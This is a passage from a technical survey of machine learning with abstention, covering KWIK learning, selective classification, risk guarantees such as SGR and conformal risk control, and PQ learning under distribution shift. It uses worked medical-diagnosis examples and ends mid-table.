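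Sayedi and colleagues have a fast algorithm for disjunctions that doesn't count hypotheses. Suppose a patient reacts to a meal if it contains at least one of several unknown allergens, and there are 20 possible ingredients. The learner sorts the ingredients into known allergens, known harmless ones and undetermined ones. It can answer with certainty if a meal contains a known allergen or only harmless ingredients. In the remaining cases it does the following:

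- If the meal contains exactly one undetermined ingredient, the learner abstains. The correct answer settles the status of that ingredient.
- If the meal contains two or more, the learner predicts a reaction. If it is wrong, all of them are harmless.

Each abstention settles one of the 20 ingredients and each mistake settles at least two, so a learner that makes M mistakes abstains at most 20 − 2M times. It makes at most 10 mistakes, half the standard bound for a learner that never abstains. For n ingredients, a more elaborate version reduces the limit from n/2 mistakes to n/3, with at most 3n/2 − 3M abstentions.

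*Learning Disjunctions* (Demaine and Zadimoghaddam, 2013) gives an algorithm that, for n variables and any fixed fraction ε, makes at most εn mistakes. Its abstentions grow only in proportion to n, although the multiplier rises very steeply as ε shrinks. The paper also proves that if an algorithm's mistakes grow more slowly than n/log n, its abstentions must grow faster than any polynomial in n. Allowing a fixed number of mistakes, such as 5 or 50, is therefore not enough to keep abstentions polynomial as the number of variables grows.

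### When the true rule is outside the class

All these results assume realizability. Without it, the surviving hypotheses can all agree and still be wrong. Suppose the bar has two instigators, Anna and Ben, although the owner's hypotheses allow for only one. Anna comes alone, the learner abstains, and there is a fight. Only the 19 hypotheses in which Anna is the instigator survive. The next night Ben comes alone. All 19 predict peace, so the learner does too, but there is another fight.

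Under the KWIK protocol, the learner receives no feedback after a prediction, so it makes the same mistake every time Ben comes alone. With yes-or-no answers, the enumeration algorithm can never detect that its hypothesis class is wrong. It receives an outcome only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, and either outcome then agrees with at least one of them, so the list of survivors never becomes empty.

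Zhang and Chaudhuri consider a mild violation of realizability, in which some hypothesis is right on all but at most l inputs. Even if l = 1 and the class contains only the rule "always healthy", any new patient could be the exception, so a learner that may never err has to abstain on every new patient. More generally, for some finite classes, a learner that may make fewer than l mistakes can't keep its number of abstentions below any fixed limit.

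A finite bound is possible again if the learner is allowed k mistakes and there are at most l exceptions, with k at least as large as l. For a finite class H, the total number of mistakes and abstentions is then at most e(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1−l)), where e ≈ 2.718. With 1,000 hypotheses and up to three exceptions, the bound is about 10,900 for three permitted mistakes, 430 for four and 163 for five. But the learner has to know l in advance, and a designer who has the wrong hypotheses may have no good estimate of how wrong they are.

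For numerical predictions, *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) allows the best hypothesis in the class to be somewhat inaccurate. An efficient learner of this kind still yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, which preserves part of the original motivation for KWIK. But learning can be much slower, even for simple problems.

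In the route problem, suppose each edge's cost can differ by up to 0.1 from the weighted sum of its three numbers. The learner deduced the cost of [0, 1, 1] from two observed costs. Each of these can now be off by 0.1, and so can the cost it is predicting, so the deduction can be wrong by 0.3. More complicated deductions can add up many more errors. Crossing the same edge again gives the same cost, so these errors don't average out as random noise would.

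### Can KWIK scale to advanced AI?

KWIK interested AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as their operators intend. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) discusses it as a way to detect when training data leave the right answer open. The paper retells a parable in which the US army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network learned to recognize brightness. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would abstain on a bright picture of an American tank and ask a person.

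Taylor and colleagues valued KWIK because it limits the number of queries and can rule out critical errors without assuming that future inputs resemble the training data. But they knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions of a few variables. They also considered realizability a strong assumption. In the tank example, the learner asks for help only because somebody gave it the hypothesis about tank type. If all its hypotheses were about brightness, they could agree on the wrong answer. Agnostic KWIK didn't solve the problem for them, because even for linear functions the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of variables. They concluded that KWIK needed significant further work before highly capable systems could use it in the real world.

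Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In her talk in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), she points out that a learner's hypotheses won't include the true model of the universe, because they have to be small enough for the learner to store. She proposes a weaker "grain of truth" assumption. Let P be an ideal prior over the possible rules and Q the learner's actual prior. The assumption requires that Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f and some fixed k. If k = 100 and P gives a rule a weight of 50%, Q must give it at least 0.5%. The learner's beliefs can still be badly distorted, but they can't exclude any rule that has a nonzero weight under P. Taylor reported encouraging initial results for online learning, though the work was unfinished.

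Taylor and colleagues also suggested extending KWIK to neural networks, and expected that this would require different statistical assumptions. The lower bound for conjunctions supports their expectation. A single artificial neuron that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold can represent any conjunction. If a class of networks includes all such neurons, a KWIK learner for that class must abstain at least as many times in the worst case as one for conjunctions. No algorithm can avoid this, so later researchers have changed the assumptions. In one newer setting, an adversary chooses only some of the inputs, and the rest come from one fixed distribution.

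## Selective classification: answering only the cases that can be answered reliably

Selective classification assumes that all cases, in training and in use, come from one fixed distribution, with no adversary. The system may make some errors as long as they are rare among the cases it answers.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The first part, f, is an ordinary classifier that can label any input x. The second, g, is a selection function. If g(x) = 1 the system answers with f(x), and if g(x) = 0 it abstains. Two numbers describe its performance:

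coverage = probability that the system answers

selective risk = (probability that it answers and is wrong) / coverage

Suppose a diagnostic system sees 1,000 patients, answers 800 and gets 16 of those wrong. Its coverage is 0.8 and its selective risk is 16/800 = 0.02. The labels that its classifier f would have given the other 200 patients don't affect either number.

Suppose these patients fall into three groups. The classifier errs on 1% of the 400 patients with clear scans, 3% of the 400 with slightly blurred scans and 20% of the 200 with very blurred ones. If it answers only the clear scans, its coverage is 0.4 and its selective risk is 1%. Adding the slightly blurred scans gives the coverage of 0.8 and risk of 2% above. If it answers every case, it makes 56 errors and its risk is 5.6%. Plotting risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. Researchers often compare systems by the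 area under this curve, and a smaller area is better.

### When abstaining is the best choice

Chow's rule gives the best decision for someone who knows the true probabilities and can put a price on abstaining. Let an error cost 1, a correct answer 0 and an abstention c. If the most likely class has probability p, answering with that class costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − p > c, so the system should abstain when

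p < 1 − c.

With c = 0.1, the system answers only if it is at least 90% sure. In the example, it would answer the first two groups and abstain on the third. For a yes-or-no question, p is never below 0.5, so the system has no reason to abstain if c is 0.5 or more.

Errors often differ in seriousness. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general rule, which is to calculate the expected loss of each possible answer and abstain if even the lowest is greater than c, the loss from abstaining. Suppose the loss is 20 for a missed cancer, 1 for a false alarm and 0.3 for abstaining. For a patient with a 3% chance of cancer, the expected loss is 0.6 for answering "healthy" and 0.97 for answering "cancer". Both are greater than 0.3, so the system should abstain, even though it is 97% sure the patient is healthy.

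The price of abstaining can be hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, mention an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. A designer can instead fix a limit on one of the two performance numbers, which gives three versions of the problem:

- **Fixed cost:** minimize the expected cost of errors and abstentions together.
- **Bounded risk:** answer as many cases as possible while keeping the selective risk at or below a target.
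- **Bounded coverage:** make the selective risk as low as possible while answering at least a given share of cases.

Franc and colleagues prove that one strategy solves all three versions of the problem. The system picks the answer with the lowest expected cost and gives it only if that cost is below a cut-off. Only the cut-off and the treatment of cases exactly on it differ between versions. In the example, an abstention cost of 0.1, a risk target of 2% and a coverage target of 80% each lead the system to answer the first two groups.

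If the risk target rises to 3%, the system can also answer for about 47 of the 200 patients with very blurred scans, chosen at random. It then makes about 25 errors in 847 answers. The target limits only the average error rate across the cases the system answers, so each of those 47 patients still faces a 20% chance of a wrong diagnosis.

### Perfect selective classification

A learner doesn't know the true probabilities and has to work from training data. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked how many cases it can answer if it must never be wrong. Their strategy applies the test from the enumeration algorithm to a fixed set of m training cases. The learner answers a new case only if every hypothesis in the version space gives it the same label, so it never errs in a realizable setting.

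No strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more cases than one that answers only when all surviving hypotheses agree. If a learner answers an input on which two surviving hypotheses disagree, the hypothesis it contradicts could be the true one.

New inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, so if disputed inputs were common, some would probably have turned up in training and settled the dispute. For a finite class H, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

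coverage ≥ 1 − (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

To see why, suppose the hypotheses in a set disagree on more than a share ε of inputs. They can all fit the training data only if none of the m training cases is a disputed input, which has probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most 2^|H| such sets, so the probability that this happens for any of them is at most 2^|H| (1 − ε)ᵐ. Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

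With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the learner is guaranteed to answer at least 30% of cases after 1,000 training cases, 93% after 10,000 and 99.3% after 100,000. An ordinary learner needs far less data to reach a low error rate, because its bound contains ln|H|, about 7, instead of |H| ln 2, about 693. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that no learner can improve on their bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Their proof uses rules that each pick out a single input, like those that force a KWIK learner to abstain exponentially often.

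Some infinite classes are also easy. If the class consists of thresholds on a single suspicion score, the learner abstains only on scores between the highest score of a healthy patient and the lowest score of a cancer patient in its training data. After 999 patients, this gap contains at most 0.2% of future patients on average. An adversary who chose the patients could make the learner abstain endlessly on the same class.

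With a second score, coverage can stay at zero however large the training set is. Suppose the true rule is a straight line in the plane of the two scores, with healthy patients on one side and sick patients on the other. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's worst case, the patients lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. Each new patient lies slightly outside the straight segment between their neighbours on the arc, so some line that fits the training data can separate that patient from the rest. The lines that fit the training data therefore disagree about every new patient, and the classifier must always abstain. For an easier distribution, such as a mixture of a fixed number of bell curves, coverage approaches 100% as the training set grows.

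When the classifiers are straight lines, the learner can apply this strategy without listing the version space. It adds the new patient to the training data as healthy and checks whether a line can still separate the two groups, then does the same with the label "sick". If a line can separate the groups in both cases, the learner abstains.

When no hypothesis is perfect, a learner can instead aim to match the best one in its class. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, show that this is possible under certain conditions if the learner may abstain on some inputs, and that the share it abstains on shrinks as the training data grow. The exact strategy has to find the hypothesis with the fewest training errors, which can take too much computation, so they use an approximation.

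### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Nobody can list the version space of a large neural network. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore take a trained network as given and only decide how confident it must be before it answers. Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), needs a confidence score, a target risk r*, a failure probability δ and m labelled calibration cases that played no part in training the network. It works as follows:

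1. Sort the calibration cases by confidence.
2. Use the score of the middle case as the cut-off. Count the cases at or above it, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Compute an upper bound b on the true selective risk.
4. If b is below r*, try a lower cut-off, which answers more cases. Otherwise try a higher one. Halve the range of remaining cut-offs each time.
5. After log₂ m rounds, rounded up, return the last cut-off and its bound.

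The bound in step 3 is the value of b that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉.

The left-hand side is the probability of k or fewer errors in n answers if the true error rate is b. If the true rate were higher than the solution for b, this probability would be even lower.

The system that answered 800 of 1,000 patients made 16 errors, an observed error rate of 2%. With δ = 0.01 and 10 search rounds, the right-hand side is 0.001, and the solution, which is the error bound SGR can guarantee, is about 4.0%. With ten times as many patients and the same proportions, the bound falls to about 2.5%. Even with no errors in 800 answers, the bound would be 0.86%. In the German screening data, roughly one in 7,700 examinations tagged "normal" turned out to be a cancer. Certifying an error rate that low at the same level of 0.001 would require about 53,000 answered cases with no errors.

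SGR divides δ by the number of rounds because each cut-off it tries increases the chance of being misled by luck. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes an alternative, choosing the cut-off on one set of labelled cases and testing only that cut-off on another. In the example, this would lower the bound from 4.0% to about 3.5%, but it requires a second set of labelled cases.

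The bound is valid even if the confidence score is useless, but a bad score leads to low coverage or to a bound that never gets down to the target. The simplest score is the softmax response. A classification network typically ends with a positive number for each class, adding up to 1, and the softmax response is the largest of these numbers. It may be a poor estimate of the probability that the answer is correct, but SGR uses only how it ranks the cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried running the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off and using the variation in its output as the score. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, the softmax response did much better, with an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage, compared with more than 20% for the other score.

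Their best-known results date from 2017 and count an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's top five guesses. With δ = 0.001 and a target error rate of 2%, the VGG-16 network answered 53.5% of test images with an error rate of 1.8%, and the ResNet-50 network answered 59.4% with an error rate of 1.9%. When only the first guess counted, ResNet-50 could answer just 26% of images at the same target. Both networks are long outdated, but the algorithm is still in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses it to decide when to trust a program that identifies molecules from mass spectra.

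### Training a network to abstain

SGR adds abstention to a network that has learned to answer everything. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) compares this to studying for an exam that covers ten topics but lets students choose five questions. A student who studies only the five easiest topics may do better than one who studies all ten.

SelectiveNet has a shared body and three outputs. One predicts the label, one decides whether to answer, and an auxiliary output predicts the label of every training case. If c is the target coverage, training minimizes

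½ [selective loss + 32 · max(0, c − coverage)²] + ½ [auxiliary loss on all cases].

The selective loss counts only the cases the network answers. On its own, it would favor a network that answers only a few easy cases, so the squared term penalizes coverage below the target. The auxiliary output trains the body on all the data, because otherwise the network might settle on the wrong subset before it has learned useful features.

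Coverage can still miss its target on new data. A SelectiveNet trained for 75% coverage answered 80% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct the coverage by using n unlabelled cases to choose a new cut-off. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true coverage is then within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the target. For 5,000 cases and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.9 percentage points. This guarantee covers only how often the system answers, and SelectiveNet still needs a method like SGR to guarantee how often those answers are right.

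At 70% coverage on CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.32%, compared with 0.42% for the softmax response of an ordinary network. At 80% coverage on photographs of cats and dogs, the error rates were 0.35% and 0.68%. At 95% coverage on house numbers, SelectiveNet had no advantage.

*COVER* (2026) cites a later finding by Feng and colleagues that these gains come mainly from a better-trained classifier, not from the selection output. Some of SelectiveNet's results fit this explanation. When Geifman and El-Yaniv restricted a network trained for 90% coverage to 80% coverage, it had a slightly lower error rate than the network trained for 80% (0.79% against 0.86%). At 70% coverage, however, the network trained for 70% had the lower error rate (0.32% against 0.51%).

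### Why real networks fall short of the ideal curve

An ideal confidence score would rank every correct answer above every wrong one. With such a score, a classifier that is right on a fraction a of all cases could answer that fraction without errors. At a higher coverage C, its accuracy would be a/C. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies the gap between this ideal and the accuracy real systems reach at each level of coverage.

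The diagnostic system with three kinds of scans is right on 94.4% of patients, so an ideal ranking would let it answer 944 out of 1,000 without an error. At a coverage of 0.8, it makes 16 errors in 800 answers, an error rate two percentage points above the ideal. If a slightly blurred scan leaves a 3% chance of error no matter how anyone analyzes it, no method can close this gap. The system already follows Chow's rule, and the scans don't contain the information it would need to do better.

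Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is at most the sum of five terms: this irreducible noise, a model too simple to represent the right rule, a confidence score that ranks cases in the wrong order, chance variation in a finite test set, and a remainder for imperfect training and changes in the inputs. Noise can widen the gap considerably. When they tested a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, on multiple-choice questions, the gap averaged over all levels of coverage was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest.

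Calibration, a popular remedy for unreliable confidence scores, does little to close the gap. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Many calibration methods adjust the scores without changing their order. The scores then match the model's accuracy more closely, but the system still answers the same cases at any given coverage. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all the network's raw outputs by one constant before turning them into probabilities. With three or more classes, this can occasionally swap the order of two cases, but too rarely to help much. In one of Rabanser and Papernot's examples, one input's confidence falls from 0.576 to 0.411 while another's falls only from 0.512 to 0.428.

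Ensembles help more because they change the order in which cases are ranked by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot got the largest reductions in the gap by averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks. They also describe a test that trains a second, small network on the classifier's internal features to predict its errors. If this network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking can be improved. On CIFAR-10, this test showed little room for improvement. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the second network predicted errors much better than the softmax response of a single network but hardly any better than the ensemble.

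More information doesn't always improve the ranking. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested an image classifier that made 708 errors on 10,000 images. One confidence score used only entropy, a measure of how evenly the network spreads probability over the classes. Another combined three signals, including distance in the network's internal feature space. The last column gives the errors under an ideal ranking.

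| Images answered | Errors with entropy | Errors with three signals | Errors with an ideal ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 34 | 0 |
| 7,000 | 43 | 111 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 98 | 171 | 0 |
| 9,000 | 281 | 286 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 708 | 708 | 708 |

The extra signals did the most harm at low coverage, which is where a cautious user would want to operate.

A guarantee on the error rate reduces coverage further. With 1,000 calibration images and a risk target of 5%, the classifier using the entropy score answered 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. The table shows that at 90% coverage the error rate would still have been only 3.1%. But 1,000 images were too few to establish this, so the method left a safety margin.

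### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control makes a different promise, that the expected loss on the next case will be at most α. It applies to any system with an adjustable setting, such as a confidence cut-off. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the method computes the total loss on n calibration cases for each setting and picks the least cautious one with

(total loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 stands for the next case, which could have the highest possible loss.

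The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the next case would be equally likely to arrive in any other order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are records drawn at random from a filing cabinet without being put back, although these draws are not independent. Under exchangeability, the next case is no more likely to be bad than any calibration case.

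The method also assumes that the loss never rises when the setting becomes more cautious. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the guarantee can fail arbitrarily badly without this assumption. This is a problem for selective classification because answering fewer cases can raise the selective risk. If the diagnostic system raises its cut-off and stops giving answers for 100 patients whom it would have diagnosed correctly, its selective risk rises from 16/800 = 2% to 16/700 = 2.3%.

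One solution is to control the generalized risk, which is the share of all cases that the system answers wrongly. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports this measure. In the example it is 16/1,000, or 1.6%. Raising the cut-off can never increase it, so ordinary conformal risk control could guarantee a generalized risk of at most 17/1,001, or about 1.7%. But when coverage is low, the answers can still be unreliable. A system that answers only 10% of cases could have a generalized risk of 1.7% and be wrong in 17% of its answers.

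Other methods work even when the loss sometimes rises as the system becomes more cautious. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that when a system chooses among m settings using n calibration cases, the expected loss exceeds α by at most an amount on the order of √(log(m)/n). Using four times as many cases therefore halves this bound. Another method, Learn then Test, assumes that each setting's risk is above α until the data show otherwise, and corrects for the number of settings it tests (*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, 2026).

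*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) applies these ideas to the answered cases. Its method first decides which cases to answer, then gives each one a set of possible labels. It keeps the sets as small as it can while bounding the risk on the answered cases.

Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, point out that a system can achieve low selective risk by answering almost nothing. Their certificate therefore puts an upper bound on selective risk and lower bounds on coverage and on utility, which is the value of the answers minus the penalty for abstaining. All three bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. If no setting qualifies, the algorithm reports that the requirements are infeasible.

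Selective risk is awkward to bound because it is a ratio, and the number of answered cases is itself random. Yu and Liu avoid the ratio by scoring every case. For a risk target α, a case scores 0 if the system abstains, −α if it answers correctly and 1 − α if it answers wrongly. The average score over the whole distribution is negative exactly when the selective risk is below α. With a target of 3%, the diagnostic system's total is 784 × (−0.03) + 16 × 0.97 = −8, an average of −0.008 over 1,000 cases, but this sample is too small to certify the target with 99% confidence.

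The certificate uses the variance of the scores, as well as their range, to decide whether an average is far enough below zero. This matters most at low coverage. If the required coverage is 1%, the safety margin grows by a factor of about 10, compared with 100 for a simpler method based on the range. On the COCO image-segmentation benchmark, the certificate reached an acceptance rate 22 percentage points higher than the range-based method could certify. On ADE20K, another image-segmentation benchmark, a simpler method did better.

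### What each guarantee depends on

| Method | What it guarantees | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | The lowest expected cost of errors and abstentions | The probabilities and costs are correct |
| Perfect selective classification | No errors; for a finite class, also a minimum coverage with probability at least 1 − δ | The true rule is in the hypothesis class and there is no noise; the coverage bound also needs independent cases from one distribution |
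| Selection with Guaranteed Risk | A selective risk no higher than the reported bound, with probability at least 1 − δ | Independent cases from one distribution; the network and the confidence score are fixed before calibration |
| Conformal risk control | An expected loss of at most α on the next case | Exchangeable cases; a bounded loss that never rises with caution |
| Yu and Liu's certificate | Bounds on selective risk, coverage and utility, with probability at least 1 − δ | Independent cases from one distribution; separate data for training, tuning and certification; candidate settings fixed before certification; bounded losses |

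The probabilities and averages in the last three rows are taken partly over random draws of the calibration data. If 100 hospitals each calibrated the same network with SGR and δ = 0.01, at most about one should have a selective risk above its bound. Conformal risk control guarantees only that the average risk over such hospitals is at most α, so many of them could have a risk somewhat above α.

These guarantees also average over patients. The 16 errors in 800 answers could all fall on 40 patients with a rare condition. The system would then misdiagnose 40% of those patients, even though its selective risk is 2%. *ReCIRC* (2026) tries to keep the risk close to the target for each kind of input. Its average guarantee holds under exchangeability, but its guarantee for particular inputs is approximate and depends on accurate estimates of how the risk varies between them. Rabanser and Papernot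 warn that a selective classifier may also abstain much more often on some groups of people than on others.

None of the finite-sample guarantees holds unchanged if new cases come from a different distribution than the calibration cases. For example, a hospital that calibrates its system on scans from one scanner and then buys another can no longer assume that the old and new scans are exchangeable.

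## When the inputs change after training

Suppose a hospital has used SGR to certify that the diagnostic system's error rate is at most 4.0% at 80% coverage. The hospital then buys a second scanner and uses it for half its patients. The new images are sharp but have a different contrast. The classifier is confident about 400 of the next 500 patients from each scanner, but of those, it is wrong about 8 from the old scanner and 60 from the new one. That makes 68 errors in 800 answers, or 8.5%. Coverage is still 80%, so the hospital can't tell from the confidence scores that the guarantee has failed.

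Other changes do less harm. If the hospital starts to see 100 clear scans, 700 slightly blurred ones and 200 very blurred ones, the same cut-off gives 22 errors in 800 answers, or 2.75%. The error rate can't rise above 3% because the slightly blurred scans, the riskiest ones the system answers, still carry a 3% risk of error. The new scanner does more harm because scans given the same confidence now carry a much higher risk.

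### Confidence and error in experiments

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) measured this effect in BERT, an early language model. BERT was trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD collection, then tested on an even mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from another source, such as news or trivia. Answers to which BERT gave a probability of about 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions but 45% of the time on the unfamiliar ones. With a single cut-off, BERT therefore answered too many unfamiliar questions. To keep 80% of its answers correct, it could answer only 48.2% of the questions, compared with 74.9% if its confidence had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

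Kamath and colleagues then trained a second, simpler model to predict BERT's errors. Coverage rose to 53.7% when they trained it on SQuAD alone, and to 56.1% when they added questions from a third source that was not in the test. When all the test questions came from one source, the second model had almost no advantage over BERT's own probabilities, which already ranked the answers within a source fairly well. Rejecting every unfamiliar question would have discarded many correct answers, since BERT answered 40% to 50% of the questions correctly in most of the other collections.

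A shift can also bring in more people from a group that the system handles badly. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examines such groups in five image and text datasets. One task was to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for tubes and miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

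In all five datasets, abstaining on low-confidence cases raised average accuracy. But in CelebA, where the task was to identify hair color in photographs, accuracy in the worst-performing group fell as the classifier abstained more. In MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answering only the half of cases with the highest confidence raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-performing group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst.

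Abstention can lower a group's accuracy because it removes unconfident answers whether they are right or wrong. Suppose a system is right about 45 of 100 patients in a group, and is confident about 15 of those 45 and 30 of the 55 it gets wrong. If it answers only the confident cases, its accuracy falls from 45% to 33%. Jones and colleagues found disproportionately many confident errors in the worst-performing groups. Abstention helped every group when they used a training method that equalizes accuracy across groups, but this method requires knowing each person's group during training.

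Newer measurements show similar problems. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested image classifiers on photographs with five levels of artificial corruption, and on a cancer detection task with images from a different hospital system. Accuracy at a given coverage fell further below the ideal curve as the shift grew stronger. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cut the number of video frames shown to Google's Gemini to a third. Gemini's confidence changed only modestly, even though it had much less evidence.

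Even when a system abstains in the right places, its results can look better than they are. *SIFT* (2026) describes a program that checks language models' written reasoning. Under distribution shift, it abstained on 51% of the samples, more often when the text was long, the language or model was unfamiliar, or the reasoning led to a wrong answer. The other 49% were therefore easier than average, so its accuracy on them can't be compared directly with the accuracy of a program that answers everything.

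### PQ learning

None of these methods has a guarantee for arbitrary new inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues showed in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that a guarantee is possible if the learner may abstain and can see the new inputs, without labels, before it decides which to answer. They call this PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The true labeling rule must belong to a known class and stay the same, but P and Q can be completely different.

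The learner needs the option to abstain because the training data may contain no information about some inputs. It needs to see the test inputs because almost every classifier makes some mistakes, and an adversary who finds a misclassified input can fill the test set with copies of it. Each copy looks normal on its own, so the learner has to see them together to notice that there are suspiciously many.

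PQ learning keeps two quantities small:

- **Errors on Q:** the probability that the learner answers a test input and gets it wrong.
- **Rejections on P:** the probability that it abstains on a new input from the training distribution.

No learner can guarantee a low rejection rate on the new distribution Q, because Q may consist entirely of inputs unlike any in the training data. But the rejection rate on Q is at most the rate on the training distribution P plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of inputs. If a learner rejects 2% of ordinary patients and 10% of patients now come from a new scanner, it rejects at most 12% overall.

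The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled data.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree. Then repeat step 2, counting only disagreements on inputs not yet rejected.
4. If there is none, answer all remaining inputs with h.

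The true rule also agrees with h on the training data. If h still gave wrong answers on more than a share ε of the test inputs, the true rule would be one of the rules that step 2 looks for, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also rejects few inputs from P, because it never rejects a training case, and a region that contains many inputs from P would probably contain some training cases.

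Suppose a disease is present when a hormone level falls in some unknown range, and all the labelled patients are healthy. The range could lie in any gap between their levels, so a learner that must never be wrong has to abstain on every new level. Rejectron starts by predicting that everyone is healthy. With 1,000 test patients and ε = 1%, it then abstains on patients in any range that contains more than 10 test patients and no training patients. When no such range is left, it can be wrong about at most 10 of the test patients it still classifies.

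For a class of VC dimension d, with n labelled training cases and n unlabelled test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the rejection rate on P is at most ε* and the error rate on Q at most 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

Ranges have VC dimension 2, so with δ = 0.01 and n = 100,000, the bounds are 4.5% for rejections and 9.0% for errors. With a million cases of each kind, they fall to 1.5% and 3.1%. Ignoring logarithmic factors, quadrupling the data halves these bounds, but it would quarter an ordinary learner's error bound when P and Q are the same. No algorithm can improve on this square-root rate in the worst case.

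Goldwasser and colleagues also trained classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters. For each letter, they added to the test set 3,000 copies of one misclassified image, each with a tiny change to a single pixel. SelectiveNet, which accepts or rejects each image without using the other test images, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.8% on the manipulated test set. A simplified variant of Rejectron, which trains a model to tell test images from training images, made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. When the new images were upper-case letters instead, SelectiveNet also did well, with an error rate of 0.8%.

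The guarantee weakens quickly if no rule in the class is perfect. When the best rule is wrong on 1% of both training and test cases, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on the test distribution Q and its rejection rate on the training distribution P are both below about 3.5%.

### Refusing the whole test set

Rejectron searches for an alternative rule at most 1/ε times, but each search can take too long because it must find the rule with the fewest errors on an artificial data set, which is NP-hard even for some very simple classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaced this step with reliable learning, in which the learner must avoid one kind of error, such as false alarms, almost entirely. The paper proved that a class is efficiently PQ learnable exactly when it is efficiently reliably learnable. Parities, which depend on whether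 the number of positive results in some group of tests is odd or even, are efficiently learnable in both senses. But an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would solve a long-standing open problem, PAC learning of DNF formulas, which are true when at least one of several conjunctions is true.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, describe a cruder option, in which the learner sees labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs, then accepts or refuses the whole test set. If the learner accepts, its error rate on the test distribution must be at most ε. If the test inputs come from the training distribution, the learner must accept. Both conditions must hold with high probability.

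A learner can check whether its inputs have changed by comparing moments, which are averages of products of input features. If the moments of the test inputs up to degree 2k differ from those of the training distribution, the learner abstains. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and predicts with its sign. This works for rules that lie between two polynomials of degree k that are close together on average over the training distribution. The squared gap between these polynomials is a polynomial of degree at most 2k, so when the moments match, the gap is also small on average over the test inputs.

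Even a tiny shift can make this test refuse everything. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) removes outliers instead. If the average square of some polynomial is much larger on the test inputs than on the training distribution, the algorithm discards the region where the polynomial is largest, because almost all the test inputs there are outliers. This gives learners that accept a test set despite a moderate shift, as well as the first PQ learners for several basic classes whose running time isn't exponential in the number of features d.

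| Class of rules | Training inputs | Time to learn when it may refuse the test set | Time for PQ learning |
|---|---|---|---|
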